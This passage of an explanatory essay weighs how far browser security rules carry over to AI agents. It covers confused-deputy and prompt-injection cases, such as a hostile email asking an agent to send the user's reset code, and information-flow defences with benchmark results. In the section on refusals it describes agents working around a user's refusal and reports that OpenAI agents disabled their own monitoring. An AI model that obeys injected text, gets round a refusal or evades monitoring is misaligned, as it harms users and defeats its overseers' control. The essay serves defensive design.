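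Chrome's agent already uses several layers of protection. It asks the user before opening sites on a fixed list of sensitive ones, such as banks, and tries to pause before making a purchase or sending a message. The critic checks individual actions, and Agent Origin Sets limit where the agent can go. Google hasn't published figures showing how much each layer contributes.

Whether people pay attention to the remaining questions will depend partly on how many there are. At Gusto, a payroll software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May 2026 had included at least one block. If Claude Code asked about every block, a Gusto developer running ten sessions a day would face questions in about one of them. Most of the blocks could be false alarms, as in the example of 10,000 requests, so the agent should still look for a safer route before asking. If it finds none, the question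 can include the one fact the user needs, such as the name of the colleague whose files the agent wants to delete.

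## Where the comparison between pages and agents holds and fails

The case for applying browser security to agents rests on five premises:

1. Pages and agents both act on content from strangers.
2. The platform can tell who supplied each piece of content.
3. The platform can list in advance the powers it might grant.
4. A program stops when the platform refuses it something.
5. Agents have institutions like those that keep browsers secure.

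If all five premises held, agent makers could copy the browser's rules and expect similar results. Where one fails, they have to change the rules that depend on it.

### Premise 1: content from strangers

This premise is true, but pages and agents have different roles. A web page's code may itself be hostile, so the browser isolates it from the user's data. An agent works for the user and needs that data, and the danger is that a stranger will mislead it.

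Security researchers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*. It has authority that an outsider lacks, and the outsider tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The term comes from a 1988 essay. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that rented out time on its computers:

1. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive its debugging output.
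2. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system folder, so the company let it write to any file there.
3. The company kept its billing records in the same folder.
4. A customer gave the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
5. The operating system saw that the compiler could write to that folder and allowed it. The compiler overwrote the billing records.

The compiler's code was correct until the company gave it the extra permission. After that, it had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to specify which to use. The company added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy preferred capabilities, in the older sense of unforgeable tickets. The customer would give the compiler a ticket that identified the output file and allowed writing to it. A customer with no ticket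 for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise new mail, and a stranger has sent a message instructing it to forward the user's latest contract. The stranger chooses the document and the recipient, and the user's login supplies the authority. A ticket that covered only the new messages would keep the contract out of the agent's reach, much as a file picker limits a page to the files the user selects. But tickets solve less of the problem for agents than for Hardy's compiler, because programmers had fixed which file the compiler used for which purpose. A model infers this from text, so a stranger's message can lead it to misuse a ticket it legitimately holds.

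Browsers can be confused deputies too. In *cross-site request forgery*, a hostile page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, and the browser attaches the user's login cookie. Sites can defend themselves by putting a secret code in their forms, where other sites can't read it. Trail of Bits compares agents' leaks between sites to this attack because the agents reuse the user's cookies. The secret code doesn't stop a misled agent, because the agent opens the bank's real form and submits it with the code included.

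### Premise 2: knowing who is speaking

A browser identifies a script's origin before running it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model, by contrast, receives its context as a single stream of tokens that may come from several sources. Researchers have therefore tried to make the program around the model track those sources, using *information-flow control*, a method from the 1970s.

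Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data two labels. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When a model combines several pieces, its output gets the strictest combination:

- The output is untrusted if any input was.
- Only people who may read every input may read the output. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one file, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

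A program checks the labels before each tool call. Depending on the tool, it can block an action that untrusted text may have influenced, or a message to someone who isn't a permitted reader.

Under the first of these checks, an agent that had read one stranger's email could do little else. Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model, as CaMeL does. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting:

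1. The program stores the emails under a placeholder, and the main model sees only the placeholder's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and answers only yes or no.
3. If the answer is yes, the second model extracts the meeting's details, and the program stores those under another placeholder.
4. The main model passes that placeholder to the calendar tool.

A hostile email can cause a false "yes" or a wrong date, but it can't give the main model new instructions. Strictly, even the "yes" is untrusted, but Costa and colleagues suggest a looser rule because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

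The paper reports that no attack in the benchmark succeeded with the checks on. But the checks alone cut the share of workplace-chat tasks completed from 93% to 20%. Hiding untrusted text as well raised it to 48%. These completion rates are for GPT-4o, which is now long out of date.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains that nobody can yet trace which inputs influenced a model's output, so the program has to assume that they all did. Labels therefore get stricter as the work goes on, a problem known as *label creep*. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 9,000 tasks and found that dividing the work among several agents helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents, but no arrangement solved the problem completely. At some point a person or a rule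 has to decide that a label can be removed. Some tasks also require an agent to follow a stranger's instructions, such as a software installation guide.

Newer systems lose less. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, apply labels to a shell by recording which files and web addresses each command actually reads. They ran 17 office tasks and 89 command-line tasks three times each with GPT-6.2 Sol:

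| Share of runs completed | No defence | FLOWSH with nobody to ask | FLOWSH with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All office tasks | 94% | 59% | 88% |
| Office tasks that mix untrusted and private data | Not reported | 22% | 78% |
| Command-line tasks | 78% | 62% | 68% |

Without approvals, FLOWSH blocked all 40 attacks, even though the researchers let the attacker control the model's output as soon as the model received hostile text. The second row is the most relevant to email, which usually combines strangers' text with private data.

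Approvals recover much of the lost work. FLOWSH needed 1.2 approvals per completed office task, compared with 6.7 for a sandbox that allowed everything but asked about each action it couldn't guarantee was safe. But the approver was simulated and never made a mistake, unlike the testers in Anthropic's trial.

The tracking also takes time. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists delay as a weakness of several such methods. Shell calls took 0.4 to 1 second with FLOWSH and less than 0.1 seconds in the plain sandbox.

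For browser agents, researchers disagree about what the labels should describe. Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this policy is insufficient, because an agent can copy private data into a public comment on the same site, and unnecessary, because many legitimate tasks carry data between sites. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues) also notes that agents often have to work across the boundaries that site isolation maintains.

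SPIDES labels the parts of a page separately, so an agent can trust a shop's own text without trusting a customer's review on the same page. On 28 imitation websites, no attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53% to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. SOPGuard was designed only to stop leaks between sites, so many of these attacks were outside its scope. Agents using SPIDES completed 67% to 86% of ordinary tasks and needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

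These results assume that the owner of each trusted website has labelled its pages correctly. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. But a shop has little reason to label its reviews until many of its customers use agents that read the labels.

### Premise 3: listing powers in advance

A web page can contain any program, but the program can affect the computer only through the interfaces the browser offers, so WebKit could refuse 16 of them by name. Agents' needs are harder to list. Wu and colleagues point out that granting permissions at installation makes sense only if people know what an app will need, whereas an agent often works that out during the task. Asking at the moment of use suits a phone app that needs a few resources, but an agent may need many more.

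A shell makes this even harder, because an agent can combine commands in ways nobody foresaw. Kim and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to compare a confidential project with published research. One of the papers contains an instruction to install a comparison tool. The agent proposes an ordinary installation command, and the user approves it, having just approved several harmless ones. The tool then sends the confidential design to the attacker. A list that allowed the agent to install packages and run programs would have permitted every step.

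FLOWSH checks a command's effects instead of predicting them. The command runs in a sandbox, which holds any file changes in a temporary layer. If a change breaks a rule, the user can see what the command did and accept or discard the changes. A network request can't be undone, so FLOWSH checks each one before it leaves. An agent can compose endless commands, but they affect the outside world in only a few ways, mainly by changing files and sending data. Premise 3 holds much better for these effects than for the commands.

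Desktop computers lack even the boundaries that browsers keep between sites. Alpert (2025), in *I don’t want AI agents controlling my laptop*, complains that there is no good way to give an agent access to everything except the password manager, the bank and a few stored keys. People do nearly all their work under one user account, so the operating system has little basis for separating these from the rest. Alpert sees more promise in separate virtual machines and in the browser, where a user could choose which sites an agent may enter. The browser's maker would have to build that control.

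### Premise 4: stopping after a refusal

A page that can't use the camera gets an error. It may keep prompting the user or block access to an article, but it can do only what its author programmed. An agent can come up with another way to do what was blocked. If a user refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent might write a short Python program that deletes it.

This persistence is often useful. Kim and colleagues also tested a simpler labelling system that required approval for every shell command, but nobody was there to give it. The agent still completed 57 of 267 command-line runs, with an average of 33 refusals in each. An agent that gave up at the first refusal would probably have finished few of them.

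Persistence becomes dangerous when an agent treats a safeguard as an obstacle to overcome. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) covers OpenAI's October disclosure that agents had interpreted routine instructions as permission for actions they should not have taken, possibly because of "benign" over-persistence.

A refusal has to block the result, however the agent tries to reach it. A sandbox without network access does this, because no command can send a file out. But a permission prompt usually covers only the action it describes. The program that runs the agent could turn a refusal into a rule for the rest of the task, such as making a folder read-only.

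Persistence also makes attacks harder to recognise. Chrome can treat a forbidden request from a rendering process as a sign of attack, but agents routinely run into limits even when they aren't under attack. A refusal is better evidence of an attack when the rules are precise. In 39 of the 45 attack runs where hostile text reached the model, FLOWSH's first request for approval concerned the attack.

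### Premise 5: matching institutions

Google, Apple and Mozilla develop the main browser engines, and each can refuse to adopt a risky interface that another proposes, as happened with Web Serial. They work on standards through the W3C, release fixes quickly and pay outsiders to report bugs.

Many agents compete with each other, but they share few rules. Roesner and Kohlbrenner compared seven agentic browsers and found that they differed on almost everything tested, including whether the agent read hidden parts of a page. The MCP standard covers tools, but not how much of a page an agent may read. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology started its programme on agent standards only in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026).

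A company can update an agent on its own servers for everyone at once, but the browser the agent uses may be out of date. Trail of Bits reported in January that many agentic browsers used versions of Chromium that were weeks or months behind on security fixes. An attacker could combine a prompt injection with a known browser bug that hasn't been fixed there.

Bug bounties exist too, and OpenAI has had one since 2023. They help only if the company accepts that a weakness is a bug. Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave the browser vendors more than 60 days' notice of their findings. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the paper was written.

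The public also knows less about agents' failures. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agents and aims to answer basic questions, such as which fields people use them in. On 16 September OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour and a voluntary reporting policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. A month later it disclosed four more incidents. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, it rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

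It would be unfair to expect agents to match the browsers of 2026 already, because browsers had few of these institutions in 1997, and 16 years passed between the first separation of sites and Barth's common definition of an origin. Companies and standards bodies can make premise 5 true with time and effort. Premise 2 is harder to make true because the problem lies in how models read text.

### An agent with only a mailbox

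Imagine an agent in an unbreakable sandbox. It has no access to files, a shell or the web, and its only tool reads and sends mail from the user's account. The user asks it to find out who wants to move Thursday's meeting and agree on a new time with them.

An attacker has just clicked "forgot password" on the user's account at a shop, so there is a reset code in the mailbox. The attacker also sends a message about Thursday's meeting, with a hidden instruction to include the latest reset code in the reply. The table shows which browser defences would help if the model obeyed:

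| Defence | Does it help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | No | The code leaves through the permitted tool |
| Same-origin policy, site isolation and Agent Origin Sets | No | The message, the code and the "send" button are all on one site |
| Trust in the publisher | No | The agent and the mail tool are both honest |
| Expiry | Slightly | The agent has less time in which to meet an attack |
| Prompt before each email | Sometimes | The user has to read the reply and notice the code |
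| Narrower tool | Yes | A reply that can contain only a date and time has no room for the code |
| Picker | Yes | The user picks the messages about the meeting, so the agent never reads the code |

The sandbox still protects the laptop, but access to the mailbox is also a way into the user's other accounts, because many websites email a reset code that lets anyone who has it choose a new password.

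An agent limited to replies can still write to the attacker, who sent one of the messages, so the tool also has to limit what a reply can contain. That restriction works for agreeing on a time but would be useless for most other correspondence, so a general mail assistant needs something more flexible.

Labels can provide some of that flexibility. If only the user and the shop may read the reset message, a program can refuse to send its contents to the attacker. This requires labels that can name people, as those of Costa and colleagues can. SPIDES labels name websites, so its confidentiality rule can't always distinguish between two recipients at the same mail service. A separate rule would make the agent ask the user before sending a reply that untrusted text had influenced, but the user would then again have to read the reply and look for the code.

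### What browser history can't settle

There are few controlled comparisons of browser protections. Google's studies of quieter prompts and site isolation compared groups of users, but neither measured how many people were harmed. There is no comparable web without the same-origin policy to measure against. Browser makers also introduced sandboxes, removed plug-ins and isolated sites during the same dozen years, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed.

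A browser design's survival does not prove that it was the safest one available. The need for compatibility with existing pages shaped site isolation and kept Flash in use for years, and Apple's refusals had a wider effect because it controlled iPhone browsers.

Good designs can also fail to spread. Hardy, who worked for a company that made a capability-based operating system, reported that such systems were usually smaller than conventional ones and performed very well. His judgement wasn't neutral, but the major desktop systems kept their access lists partly because of the cost of replacing existing software. So if today's browsers don't use an idea, that is weak evidence against using it for agents.

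Agent makers could collect better evidence than browser makers did. A company could randomly assign each user one of two permission designs. Reviewers who don't know which design each user had could then count the harmful actions in the logs.
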